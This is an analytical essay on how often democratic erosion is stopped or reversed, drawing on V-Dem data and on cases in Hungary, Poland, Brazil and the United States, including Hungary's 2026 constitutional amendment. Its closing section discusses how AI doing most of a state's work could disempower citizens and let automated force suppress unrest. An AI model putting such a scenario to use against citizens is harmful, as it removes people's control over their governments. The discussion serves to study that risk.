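A regulation adopted in December 2020 lets a qualified majority of governments, rather than all of them, suspend payments if breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU's budget. To end a Hungarian and Polish veto of that budget, EU leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on it. The Commission began proceedings against Hungary in April 2022, weeks after Orbán won his fourth election in a row. That December the governments suspended €6.3 billion, and the Commission held back much more under other rules.

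In 2023 this pressure led Hungary's parliament to give more power to a council of judges that oversees how the courts are run, which the retirement case had not achieved. The Commission then made about €10 billion available to Hungary, one day before a summit at which Orbán was threatening to block membership talks with Ukraine. The EU had money it could have withheld while Hungary's courts were still largely independent, but it did not yet have the regulation. By the time it did, Orbán had been in power for a decade and had learned to bargain with his veto.

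### Resisting before the intent is clear

Evidence of a leader's intentions usually grows as the means of resisting him shrink. Kaufman describes this trade-off for the period before an illiberal party takes office. At first, many combinations of other parties could keep it out, but those parties see little reason to cooperate. Once the danger is obvious, the illiberal party has more to offer potential allies, and fewer coalitions can stop it. The trade-off gets worse after it takes office, because the government can also remove the judges and officials who might act on the evidence.

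Gamboa told Gultasli that she agrees with her critics that institutions could not have stopped Venezuela's government in 2015, because the government controlled those institutions by then. She still thinks oppositions should contest elections under such governments, but that they may need to protest as well. In Guatemala in 2023, Indigenous groups and others protested to defend Bernardo Arévalo's election victory, which hostile prosecutors might otherwise have overturned.

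Uribe's opponents in Colombia partly avoided the timing problem because they did not need to prove what he intended. A recorded vote or a complaint about campaign funding is reasonable whether a president is a would-be autocrat or merely careless. In the earlier example of a government that may be planning six harmful steps, resisting meant a loss of 10 units, and people had to be at least 42 percent sure of the plan before resisting the first step was worthwhile. A milder response that means a loss of only 2 units and has half the chance of success is worthwhile once they are about 17 percent sure.

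But such tactics work only while the rules allow a minority to delay legislation. Before the opposition returned in 2010, Venezuela's legislature changed its procedures to stop it from obstructing bills in the same way. Hungary's governing parties, with their two-thirds majority, needed only five weeks to pass a new constitution.

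## How often is erosion stopped or reversed?

Opponents stopped Álvaro Uribe in Colombia but failed to stop Hugo Chávez in Venezuela. Scholars study such cases because they are instructive, so they cannot show which outcome is more common. Finding out requires a list of every democracy that began to erode and what became of it. Most published figures come from V-Dem's lists, and the answer depends heavily on V-Dem's rules for which cases to include.

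### How V-Dem detects erosion

V-Dem asks experts hundreds of questions about each country, such as how hard its government tries to censor the media. Five or more experts usually answer each question, and most questions use a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines the answers, adjusts for experts who are harsher or less consistent than others, and estimates a margin of error. V-Dem then condenses the results into indices from 0 to 1. Its electoral index covers voting rights, the fairness of elections, and freedom of speech and association. Its liberal index adds the limits that courts and legislatures place on the executive.

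*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classifies a country as autocratizing once yearly falls of more than 0.01 on the electoral index add up to more than 0.1. A country that loses 0.03 a year therefore qualifies only in its fourth year, and V-Dem then backdates the start. Cambodia joined the list in the 2026 edition, with a start date of 2015, because a decade of small declines had together passed the threshold.

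The electoral index leaves out courts and legislatures, so a leader who captured the courts but left elections and the press alone would never appear on the list. But few leaders do this. Media censorship had worsened in 32 of the 44 countries that V-Dem counted as autocratizing at the end of 2025.

Those 44 countries held 41 percent of the world's population. Only 18 countries were democratizing, and they held 5 percent. Of the 44, 28 had been democracies when their decline began. Fifteen of those 28 had since broken down, meaning V-Dem now classed them as autocracies. Another eight had joined the list only in the latest two editions, so they had had little time to break down. The other five had been eroding for longer and were still democracies.

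Elections can continue after a breakdown in this sense. V-Dem has classed Hungary since 2018 as an electoral autocracy, meaning that it holds multiparty elections but they fall short of free and fair. Hungarians voted their government out in such an election a month after the report came out.

The number of autocratizing countries fell from a peak of 50 in 2021 to 44, but this is weak evidence of correction. Eleven countries left the list in the latest edition, and V-Dem regards only four of these exits as good news. In most of the other seven, the decline had only levelled off. Russia and Turkey also no longer count as autocratizing, because they have become stable autocracies.

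### How many eroding democracies recover

In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) searched V-Dem's data since 1900 for U-turns, in which a decline in democracy is followed by a recovery. The recovery must begin within five years of the end of the decline and raise the electoral index by at least 0.1. Their working paper found 98 U-turns up to 2022. Slides by Nord (2025) update the count to 102, or 52 percent of the 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023.

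Scheppele's *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) cites the later version of the study for the claim that nearly 70 percent of the 102 cases became democracies. That looks too high, since only 50 of the 98 cases in the working paper ended as democracies. In the working paper, 69 percent returned to roughly their earlier score, but many of those countries had been autocracies before the decline and were autocracies again after it.

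Scheppele also reports that 45 of the 102 U-turns began in democracies, that 39 of these democracies broke down, and that 33 of the 39 (85 percent) became democracies again. The sample includes only countries that turned around, which excludes Chávez's Venezuela and Erdoğan's Turkey, so the 85 percent can't be used as the chance that a broken-down democracy will recover.

*U-turns* (2025), a V-Dem policy brief, covers failures as well as recoveries. Between 1994 and 2023, 64 episodes of autocratization began in democracies, and the outcome was known for 49 of them. Democracy survived in eight and broke down in 41. It later returned after about 54 percent of the breakdowns, or roughly 22. Democracy therefore survived or returned in about 30 of the 49 episodes, or around three in five. The brief also puts recoveries at 42 percent of all episodes, which implies slightly fewer. More than half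 of all democracies had no such episode in those thirty years.

These figures mix gradual erosion with sudden shocks. The 98 U-turns since 1900 include Denmark's liberation from German occupation and five cases in Argentina, most of which involved coups. The average decline in a U-turn lasted only 2.9 years, far shorter than the declines in Hungary or Venezuela. Gradual erosion is more common in the recent cases, but the brief's totals since 1994 do not separate it from coups.

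The brief concludes that opponents need to act early. Successful opponents typically halted the decline and began to reverse it within four to six years, about one electoral cycle. No democracy that broke down, except possibly Bolivia, had regained its earlier level after more than ten years of erosion. If Hungary recovers fully after sixteen years under Orbán, it will be a clear exception.

The pattern is real, but it does not prove that early action made the difference. Quick reversal itself makes an erosion short, and opponents may have succeeded quickly because the leader was weak. Leaders who last ten years are probably stronger on average than those who last four.

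### How long recoveries last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, studied what happened to countries after they had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. They called a recovery enduring if the country's electoral index did not fall by more than 0.05 over the following five years. Most recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Of the 21 since then, five were too recent to judge, and only two of the other 16 passed, those in Mali and Malawi. Both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year, although V-Dem classed Malawi as a borderline democracy again in 2025.

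Bianchi and colleagues give 10.5 percent, but two out of 16 is 12.5 percent, so their counts and percentages do not quite match. On either figure, nearly 90 percent of recent recoveries failed the test. Scheppele overstates this result by describing these countries as having "experienced another autocratic episode". V-Dem requires a fall of more than 0.1 for an episode, while Bianchi and colleagues require half as much.

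The optimistic and pessimistic findings are compatible because Nord and colleagues ask whether a country's democracy recovered, while Bianchi and colleagues ask whether the recovery lasted. Some hypothetical countries show how much the criteria for recovery matter. V-Dem draws the line between democracy and autocracy at roughly 0.5 on the electoral index.

| Score before, at the lowest point, after recovery, and five years later | U-turn for Nord and colleagues? | Enduring for Bianchi and colleagues? |
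|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.45, 0.68, 0.66 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.70, 0.45, 0.68, 0.62 | Yes | No, though still a democracy |
| 0.35, 0.20, 0.33, 0.33 | Yes | Not counted, because it was never a democracy |
| 0.70, 0.30 for seven years, 0.75, 0.75 | No, because recovery began too late | Not counted |
| 0.80, 0.73, 0.80, 0.80 | No, because the fall was too small | Not counted |

Argentina resembles the fourth row. Its military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983 gave way to a democracy that lasted for decades, but the recovery began six years after the decline ended, too late to count as a U-turn under the five-year rule. The rule does count three earlier recoveries in Argentina between 1950 and 1974, although each ended in another coup within about two years.

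The test for endurance is also somewhat harsh. It starts from the level a country reached at the end of its recovery, which is usually a high point, so some decline afterwards is likely. A recovery that finished in 2019 could have failed the test by 2022, when the data ended, but three years was too short for it to pass. The comparison with the period before 1994 may also make the earlier period look better than it was. Bianchi and colleagues object to treating the liberation of the Netherlands like recovery from an elected autocrat, but their earlier cases come from the same list.

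Even so, 14 failures out of 16 is a lot. The rates above suggest that of every 100 democracies that began to erode after 1994, about 16 avoided breakdown, 45 broke down and recovered, and 39 broke down without recovering in the period studied. Only five or six of the 45 would then have held their new level for five years. The study did not test how durable the 16 that avoided breakdown were, because they had never become autocracies.

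Whether a country counts as corrected depends on what is meant to be restored. Voters may remove a leader while judges loyal to that leader stay in place, as happened in Poland. V-Dem counts Poland as a U-turn, although its score remains below the 2015 level. V-Dem also still counts Zambia as a U-turn, though it has again classed the country as an autocracy. Removing the leader is a success if the test is whether people notice erosion and act, but the record is much worse on whether they get back what they lost.

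### Attempts that leave no trace

The fifth country in the table saw its score fall by 0.07 and then fully recover. It may be the table's best example of correction, but neither study would include it. A list based on large falls in the score will also tend to miss countries like the 13 in Kaufman's comparison, where politicians whose commitment to democracy was doubtful did little lasting damage.

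The answer may be different if we count would-be autocrats instead of eroding democracies. *Aspiring Authoritarians Are Often Beaten*, a newsletter article from The Progress Network, reports that the political scientist Javier Corrales and his co-authors found that would-be autocrats who govern democracies are usually defeated. This need not contradict V-Dem's figure that 84 percent of eroding democracies break down, because many would-be autocrats may lose before their countries have eroded enough to count. But deciding who is a would-be autocrat introduces its own bias, because it is easier to see that a leader wanted to dismantle democracy once he has tried, and a leader who gave up early may look like an ordinary politician.

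Unfinished episodes distort the figures as well. V-Dem can record a breakdown as soon as it happens, but a survival only once the decline has ended. Fifteen of the 64 episodes since 1994 had no known outcome in 2023. The breakdown rate for all 64 will be between 64 percent, if all 15 democracies survive, and 88 percent, if none does.

The same problem makes U-turns look too common. An episode is finished once it reverses, so the finished episodes leave out long erosions like Hungary's that are still open. Between the mid-1990s and 2022, 32 of the 46 finished episodes, almost 70 percent, had turned around, but another 40 were still under way. Depending on how those 40 end, the final share could range from 37 to 84 percent. Nord and colleagues suggested that about 28 of the 40 might turn around if the trend continued. By the end of 2025, the *Democracy Report* listed only five current U-turns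 in which the recovery had begun since 2022. More may follow, since some of these erosions could last for years.

### Do the experts exaggerate the decline?

All of these figures rest on experts' judgements. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) looked instead at facts that need less interpretation, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. Experts who constantly read about a crisis of democracy may have started scoring countries more harshly. Alternatively, leaders may have moved to subtler methods that simple indicators miss. Little and Meng could not rule out this second explanation, but they thought the existing evidence did not justify accepting it.

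Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that the supposedly objective indicators cover only part of democracy and also involve judgement. They also checked whether V-Dem's coders had become more pessimistic and found little evidence that they had.

Hungary shows why V-Dem has a point. Orbán's party won four elections in a row between 2010 and 2022, as Angela Merkel's did in Germany between 2005 and 2017, so counting election wins alone cannot distinguish the two countries. After Orbán's defeat in 2026, Hungary looks like an ordinary democracy by that measure, and his sixteen years in power look like a long run of electoral success.

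But Little and Meng's doubt is hard to dismiss, because the datasets that Waldner and Lust discuss agreed poorly about whether countries were getting worse. Over the past decade, V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression declined substantially in 44 countries and its scores for the quality of elections in 22, whereas the declines might have been uniform if coders had simply become gloomier. But judging whether journalists censor themselves takes more interpretation than judging whether an election took place, so gloom could affect the first judgment more.

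Biased coding could also make correction look more common than it is. If experts mark down a government they dislike and mark up the one that replaces it, a routine change of power will look like erosion followed by recovery. The sceptics' argument therefore gives no clear reason to think that real erosion is corrected more often than it is in V-Dem's figures.

The size of the global decline also depends on how countries are weighted. The average country's score on the liberal index has fallen by 10 percent since its peak in 2012. The population-weighted average has fallen by 30 percent since 2003, partly because India's large population gives it so much weight.

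### Rich democracies rarely die

In 1997 Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina's in 1975. Thailand was richer than that when a coup ended its democracy in 2006, and Hungary was much richer when it ceased to be a democracy by V-Dem's classification. The general link between wealth and democratic survival has held up better than the strict income threshold. Brownlee and Miao (2022), in *Why Democracies Survive*, argue that backsliding in richer and older democracies seldom ends in breakdown. Treisman has argued from historical data that the risk is concentrated in poorer and newer democracies and is very low in rich, long-established ones.

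Levitsky and Way (2023), in *Democracy's Surprising Resilience*, point out that the vast majority of countries that became democracies between 1975 and 2000 stayed democratic after the favourable international conditions of that time ended. They credit economic development, urbanization and the difficulty of sustaining an autocracy. Development may help because people with independent incomes can oppose the government without risking their livelihoods, as in the poor Hungarian villages that voted for Tisza.

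V-Dem's high breakdown rate is consistent with the low breakdown rate of rich democracies, because V-Dem's rate covers only democracies that have already eroded considerably, and rich democracies seldom have. That may be changing, since V-Dem's 2026 list includes seven members of the European Union, Britain and the United States. Only Hungary has broken down among these nine, but six of them joined the list in that edition, so their survival so far is weak evidence that wealth protects a democracy once erosion has begun.

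The historical record also includes many coups, which are rare in rich countries. If wealth mainly prevents coups, it may protect rich countries less against elected leaders who change the rules.

### Survival through incumbents' mistakes

When an eroding democracy avoids breakdown, the incumbent has often made a serious error. V-Dem's brief, drawing on Williamson and colleagues, lists economic mismanagement and high-level corruption as typical errors, which reduce leaders' support and make them easier to remove by election or impeachment. Some autocrats have made similar mistakes after a breakdown, such as calling a referendum they wrongly expected to win. In Costa Rica in 1948, the government annulled an election result, which set off a civil war, and the country democratized soon afterwards.

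If democracy's survival depends on such errors, the past rate of correction is a poor guide to how often erosion would be corrected under a more capable leader. It would also mean that opponents sometimes defeated a leader who was eroding democracy without persuading many voters that the erosion mattered. Voters may have removed the leader because of prices or a bribery scandal and protected the courts without intending to.

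However, in hindsight, nearly every defeated leader seems to have blundered. Successful leaders blunder too, as Erdoğan did with inflation before he won in 2023. A better test would compare leaders who made similar mistakes to find out why only some lost power.

According to the brief, clean elections and independent electoral authorities helped reverse erosion in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023, and independent courts and broad opposition coalitions also mattered. A leader's mistake gives opponents an opportunity, but they need a working election or court to use it. Venezuela's opposition won the 2015 legislative election during an economic collapse, but it had no independent court to protect its victory.

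## What happens after voters remove the leader?

Hungary had no independent constitutional court in 2026, but Viktor Orbán could still lose an election. On 12 April, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won about 54 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament, or 71 percent. Orbán's Fidesz won 38 percent of the vote and 52 seats. Orbán conceded that night and later chose not to take his seat. The new government took office on 12 May, in what Südosteuropa-Gesellschaft (2026) describes as the fastest handover since 1990.

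### How Tisza won under Orbán's rules

The political scientist Hanna Folsz explains in The Europe Center's *Hungary's 2026 Election Signals Democratic Shift* (2026) that Fidesz had written election rules that favoured large parties with rural support. In each of 106 districts, the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. This helped Fidesz as long as it was the largest party. In 2026 Tisza led by 16 points nationally, so Fidesz could win only the few districts where its margin against Tisza was more than 16 points better than its national margin.

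The other 93 seats come from party lists, and the law also helps the winner there. Suppose a Tisza candidate beats a Fidesz candidate by 27,000 votes to 19,000. The law adds the loser's 19,000 votes to the Fidesz list as compensation. It also adds Tisza's winning margin of almost 8,000 votes to the Tisza list, although Tisza already has the seat.

Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, points out that the result nearly mirrors the one in 2022, when 54 percent of the vote gave Fidesz 68 percent of the seats. The rules that had protected Orbán thus gave Magyar the majority he needed to undo Orbán's system. If seats had matched votes, Tisza would have had about 110, a comfortable majority but more than 20 short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution. Magyar would then have had to work around Orbán's appointees and the laws that take a two-thirds majority to change.

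To benefit from those rules, an opposition party had to become the largest. Tisza refused to work with the six parties whose alliance had failed in 2022. Most of their voters moved to Tisza anyway, which helped remove Orbán but left parliament without a left-wing, liberal or green party for the first time since 1990. The only party there besides Tisza and Orbán's alliance is the radical right Mi Hazánk.

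Tisza also had to reach people in places where Fidesz controlled the local news and jobs. Magyar, a former Fidesz official, presented Tisza as the real patriotic party, avoided divisive subjects and held rallies in towns and villages of every size. Stagnation and corruption gave people a reason to listen. In the last weeks of the campaign, a former police captain described on camera how the domestic intelligence service had tried to recruit informers inside Tisza.

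Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, thinks the decisive change was that people stopped feeling alone. Villagers had learned to keep their political opinions to themselves, so each could easily believe that the neighbours supported Orbán. They learned otherwise when Tisza signs appeared in ordinary windows. This fits the models in which citizens hold back because they fear too few others will join them, though it is only one observer's account. Independent pollsters had predicted the result for months, but Ésik admits he and many other observers did not dare believe it.

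Ésik also argues that Orbán kept his base and lost because so many new people voted, which seems only half right. Turnout rose from 69.6 percent in 2022 to 79 percent. Fidesz's share of eligible voters (turnout multiplied by vote share) fell from about 38 percent to about 30 percent, so it lost roughly a fifth of its voters. Tisza's share was about 17 points higher than the opposition alliance's in 2022, and the rise in turnout can explain only 9 or 10 of those points. The rest must have come mainly from people who had voted for Fidesz or smaller parties.

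### Rebuilding with a two-thirds majority

Orbán's appointees stayed in office after he lost. Hungary's president, Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz parliament had elected in 2024, had a mostly ceremonial job, but he could send any bill to the Constitutional Court. Péter Polt, formerly Orbán's chief prosecutor, presided over that court. The existing legal way to remove Sulyok was for parliament to impeach him, but Polt and other Orbán appointees on the court would have judged the case.

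The government decided to change the constitution instead. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office. The limit counts past terms, so it bars Orbán from returning to the post, and it will also bind Magyar (Bayer 2026, *Verfassungsänderung in Ungarn*). A much larger package, the 17th amendment, followed on 13 July. It ended Sulyok's term and let parliament elect a replacement for up to five years, or until a new constitution takes effect. *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska 2026) describes the other main changes.

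| | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| President of the Constitutional Court | Parliament elects | The judges elect |
| Constitutional judges | 12-year terms, no age limit | Nine-year terms, retirement at 70 |
| Tax and budget laws | Largely exempt from the Court's review | The Court can review them |
| Heads of the supreme court and the judicial office | Nine-year terms | Six-year terms, with judges helping to choose the candidates |
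| Matters needing a two-thirds vote | About 35 areas, including taxation | Fewer, without taxation, public finances or state property |
| Budget Council | Could veto the budget | No veto |
| Members of parliament | No limit on service | 12 years, counting past service |

Several of these changes, such as the end of the Budget Council's veto, remove traps that would have made it very hard for a government with an ordinary majority to govern.

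The amendment passed by 139 votes to 6, and Fidesz boycotted the session, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). The Irish Times' *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that Sulyok signed the law that ended his own term, saying he had no choice. Four of the fifteen constitutional judges, including Polt, lost their posts on 1 September because they had reached the new age limit.

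In August, parliament elected András Baka as president. Baka had been head of Hungary's supreme court until 2012, when Orbán's government used its two-thirds majority to change the constitution and end his term three and a half years early. He had criticised the government's plans for the courts, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that his removal had violated his rights. The president he replaced had also been removed early in the same way, by a later two-thirds majority.

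The government also suspended the news service of public television and radio, which Magyar called a propaganda factory, and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, an agency that Orbán's critics accused of intimidating them. The 17th amendment created an authority to find and recover unlawfully obtained public property. In July, investigators looking into alleged embezzlement went to Fidesz's data centre. Such investigations are hard to avoid after sixteen years of complaints about corruption, but they also mean that a new government is investigating its main rival while replacing the people who are supposed to check its power.

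### Restoration or repetition?

Magyar's supporters say he is doing what he promised. He told voters he would remove Sulyok, and about 70 percent of Hungarians supported the removal. They argue that Sulyok failed in his main duty as president by doing nothing while Orbán's government broke the rules, and that long terms of office need not be respected when one party used them to stay in control after losing. They also point out that much of the amendment limits the new government. The Constitutional Court can now strike down Magyar's budgets, although it could not strike down most of Orbán's, and Magyar will not choose the court's president.

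Hungary also had some reason to hurry. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, notes that part of the EU money frozen under Orbán was about to expire, and that the country badly needed it for health care and other public services. He calls the dismissals perilous but necessary.

Lawyers who had criticised Orbán for years were less comfortable. The government published the draft amendment on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment, while the legal minimum is eight, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The Draft 17th Amendment of the Fundamental Law*. One sentence in the "miscellaneous" provisions removed the president, and the official reasons for it hardly went beyond an "extraordinary authorisation by the voters".

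Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objected that Sulyok and Polt were removed without due process, and compared the new age limit with the one Fidesz used to force out senior judges in 2011. The comparison of methods is fair, but constitutional judges had retired at 70 under the settlement of 1989 and 1990, until Fidesz abolished that limit in 2013 to keep five judges it preferred. The new limit therefore restores an old rule, and it also removes a person whom the prime minister had publicly asked to resign.

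The critics want different things. Gizińska reports that the Helsinki Committee, Human Rights Watch and a law clinic at Central European University all oppose ending a president's term through a one-off amendment. The Helsinki Committee takes a more permissive position in its own opinion. It accepts that removing Sulyok could be justified, and it would have removed more constitutional judges than the government did. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (2026), Committee lawyers Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek propose dismissing every judge whom Fidesz chose without giving the opposition a real say. An age limit removes a 70-year-old judge regardless of how they were appointed, while keeping a 55-year-old whom Fidesz picked alone.

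They also think the government was too timid about the head of the supreme court, András Varga Zs. Fidesz had installed him through a law written for him, even though he had almost no experience as a judge. The amendment leaves it to other judges to start his removal, and the government has suggested that two-thirds of those voting would have to agree, so he would stay in office even if 60 percent voted against him.

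Fazekas and colleagues, following the Venice Commission, suggest that a government may dismiss protected officials to restore the rule of law if it gives clear reasons, consults widely first, goes no further than necessary and lets an independent process choose the successors. The 17th amendment does poorly on reasons and consultation. On the choice of successors, it gives judges more say over who runs the ordinary courts, but it gives the opposition no say over new constitutional judges, whom Tisza has enough seats to elect alone.

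The 12-year limit on members of parliament is the hardest part to defend. It wasn't needed to repair the courts, and it appeared without public debate. At the next election, it will prevent 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again, but almost none of Tisza's, who are nearly all new.

Fidesz calls the whole amendment "constitutional revenge". Its parliamentary leader, Gergely Gulyás, said that the amendment undermined the rule of law and restricted democracy, and resigned the leadership because the limit would keep him out of the next parliament. Ancsy (2026) reports in *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten* that the party presented its legal case to a visiting Venice Commission delegation in October. It argued that the limit deprives voters of candidates they may want, that parliament had cut short the terms of the president and five constitutional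 judges (four in most other accounts), and that people have too little protection against the new asset recovery authority. Writing from Washington in *Democratic Mandate, Sovereign Duty*, McCarthy (2026) added that voters had not asked Magyar to weaken institutions that helped Hungary resist the EU.

Two of the main points in Fidesz's complaint, on the term limit and on the early dismissals, are close to what independent lawyers say, so the complaint is more than hypocrisy, even though Fidesz did most of these things itself after 2010. The better reply is that the two governments used similar methods for different ends. Orbán's amendments mostly took powers away from the courts, while Magyar's mostly give them back. The exceptions, above all the 12-year limit, happen to help Tisza.

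The new constitution should provide better evidence of the government's intentions. As of late November, the Venice Commission was due to answer questions from both Sulyok and the government at its December meeting, according to Sereg (2026), in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. In early December the government published a plan for a 40-member body to help prepare the constitution, with seats for the opposition, civic groups and universities. This is already more than Fidesz offered in 2011, although the government will write the final text. Gábor (2026), in *Így készül az új alkotmány*, quotes the political scientist Gábor Török, who sees self-restraint in the plan but notes that the body will have no decision-making power.

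### Repair with less power: Poland, Brazil and the United States

In Poland, Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023 after eight years in government. Donald Tusk's coalition won enough seats to govern but not the three-fifths needed to override a presidential veto, and President Andrzej Duda was an ally of the defeated party. When parliament passed bills to reform the Constitutional Tribunal and the council that nominates judges, Duda sent them unsigned to the Tribunal, which Law and Justice's appointees controlled.

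Tusk's government therefore looked for ways around the president. In December 2023 it used company law to dismiss the managers of public television and radio. After Duda vetoed the broadcasters' funding, it put them into liquidation, which let its own appointees keep running them. In 2024 it stopped publishing the Tribunal's judgments, saying that some of the judges had no right to sit. Law and Justice had also withheld Tribunal judgments in 2016. The coalition hoped to win the presidency in 2025, but Karol Nawrocki, backed by Law and Justice, won with 50.9 percent of the vote and also vetoed the government's bills.

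Poland and Hungary had opposite problems. In Poland, Tusk had too little power to repair the courts by ordinary legislation, so he stretched the law. In Hungary, Magyar could change the law whenever it got in his way, and nobody could make him slow down. Hungary's repair has gone much faster, but it depends more on the self-restraint of the people doing it.

Brazil's new government had less to rebuild. Jair Bolsonaro had governed for only four years, without a majority of his own in Congress, and had not gained control of the courts. He narrowly lost to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022, and in January 2023 his supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. The electoral court barred Bolsonaro from office until 2030. In September 2025, a panel of the Supreme Court sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

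Lula did not need to change the constitution for any of this, because independent judges did it. But this made the judges very powerful. Justice Alexandre de Moraes, a target of the alleged plot, supervised the investigation and then helped decide the case. His defenders say the court had to act because the chief prosecutor under Bolsonaro had done so little. Even so, a court that saves a democracy in this way makes enemies who will later want to weaken the court, and some of their complaints will be reasonable.

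In the United States, voters removed Donald Trump in 2020 after one term. The Senate fell ten votes short of convicting him over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, so it could not bar him from office. In 2022 Congress tightened the rules for counting electoral votes, but it did not pass broader limits on presidential power. Trump won again in November 2024, before either criminal case about his attempt to overturn the 2020 election had reached trial.

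V-Dem reports that the American score on its liberal democracy index then fell by 24 percent in 2025 alone, more than twice the average country's decline since 2012. Executive aggrandizement is usually slow, but it can evidently happen fast. A president whose party controls Congress can do a great deal in a few months with executive orders and dismissals, especially if he has held the job before and knows where he met resistance.

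Experts noticed the erosion at once. Bright Line Watch, which regularly surveys American political scientists, found that their average rating of American democracy fell from 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, and it was still close to 55 in September. The erosion was fast and visible, but Congress did little to stop it. In that case at least, slow recognition cannot have been the main reason for weak resistance.

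Voters' first national opportunity to respond was the November 2026 midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. From January 2027 they can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to pass the president's budgets, but they cannot remove the president without many Republican votes in the Senate. It is unclear how far voters were defending democracy, since the president's party has lost House seats in all but two midterm elections since the Second World War. But the vertical check worked in the sense that the election took place and the president's party lost it.

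### The price of a late correction

Voters took sixteen years to remove the leader in Hungary, eight in Poland, and four in Brazil and the United States. Early removal limited the damage Bolsonaro and Trump could do in their first terms, but it did not determine whether they could run again. Brazil's courts barred Bolsonaro from running, and Hungary's parliament has barred Orbán from becoming prime minister again, while Trump remained free to run. Barring a defeated leader gives the new government time to repair the damage, but it also takes a choice away from voters and cannot stop the leader's party from returning to power under someone else.

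In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele describes Poland, Brazil and the United States as still moving back and forth between autocracy and democracy, and argues that Hungary has deeper damage to repair than any of them. Magyar took over a civil service full of people who had cooperated with Orbán or gone along with him, and he had no one to replace them with. Eleven of the fifteen constitutional judges who served under Orbán were young enough to stay. More than €1 billion of EU money had already expired at the end of 2024. The correction came too late for the judges whom Fidesz forced to retire at 62 in 2012, who were at least 76 by the time the party lost.

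The repair itself may also harm Hungary. Parliament has now twice, under opposing governments, used a two-thirds majority to end the term of an official who is supposed to be independent of it. Either Fidesz or Tisza has won at least two-thirds of the seats at every general election since 2010, so the next government may well have the votes to do it again.

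## Does the precedent hold for institutions run by AI?

Hungarians could remove Viktor Orbán because his government still needed their votes, and Péter Magyar could start replacing Orbán's appointees because other people could do their jobs. If AI did most of a state's work, people might lose both kinds of leverage. Whether the history of backsliding applies to such a state depends partly on why governments serve their citizens.

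### Why states need their people

Kulveit and colleagues think people keep governments and economies roughly in line with their wishes in two ways. They do it explicitly when they vote, strike and choose what to buy. They also do it implicitly, because governments and economies depend on them. Even a ruler who cares nothing for his subjects needs them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so he has a reason to educate them and to avoid provoking them too far. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this implicit influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because no state has ever existed without it.

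AI could weaken this dependence in several ways. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing their profits and would lose little revenue by neglecting schools. If machines replaced soldiers and police, the government would no longer have to fear that its forces would refuse to fire on a crowd. And if software drafted laws and decided cases, fewer officials could apply a harsh rule leniently, and ordinary people might need their own software to understand the law.

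The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their income from oil or other resources rather than from taxing their citizens. Such governments can ignore most people as long as they share the money with the elite and the army. Not needing to tax people may make it easier for a government to abandon democracy, but it is not enough by itself. Hugo Chávez's Venezuela seems to fit the pattern, but the country had been an oil-funded democracy for forty years before him, and Norway stayed democratic after it struck oil in 1969.

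Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that votes can protect people whose work the economy doesn't need. But retired people live among workers who expect to retire, and no country has tested whether votes would still protect people if hardly anyone worked.

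Governments could replace lost wages by paying everyone an income out of AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Hungary's public-works scheme, in which some villagers relied on the mayor for their only wage, shows on a small scale how officials can use that kind of dependence.

### Would people fight back?

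Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance, and he describes several ways it could arise. People respond to what they think AI is doing to them as well as to what it actually does, so layoffs blamed on AI can create opponents of AI even if a bad business decision caused them. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than workers in earlier waves of automation. People also tend to push back when they feel someone is taking away a freedom, which psychologists call reactance. And countries have different laws and institutions, so he doubts that AI would spread evenly enough to produce the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

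Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could change society before the technology arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". If enough people expect to lose control, they may force governments to restrict AI, and the loss of control they predicted would then not happen.

Kulveit and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their original paper answers part of Jedlička's criticism. They consider whether the state, the economy and culture could keep one another in check, and argue that influence among them can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape laws and public attitudes. They add that a country that held back from AI might keep its citizens in charge but fall behind economically, which would leave the strongest economies in the states whose people had the least say. Jedlička is right that their account of open revolt is thin, since they suggest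 only that governments with enough surveillance and automated force could stop unrest before it threatened them.

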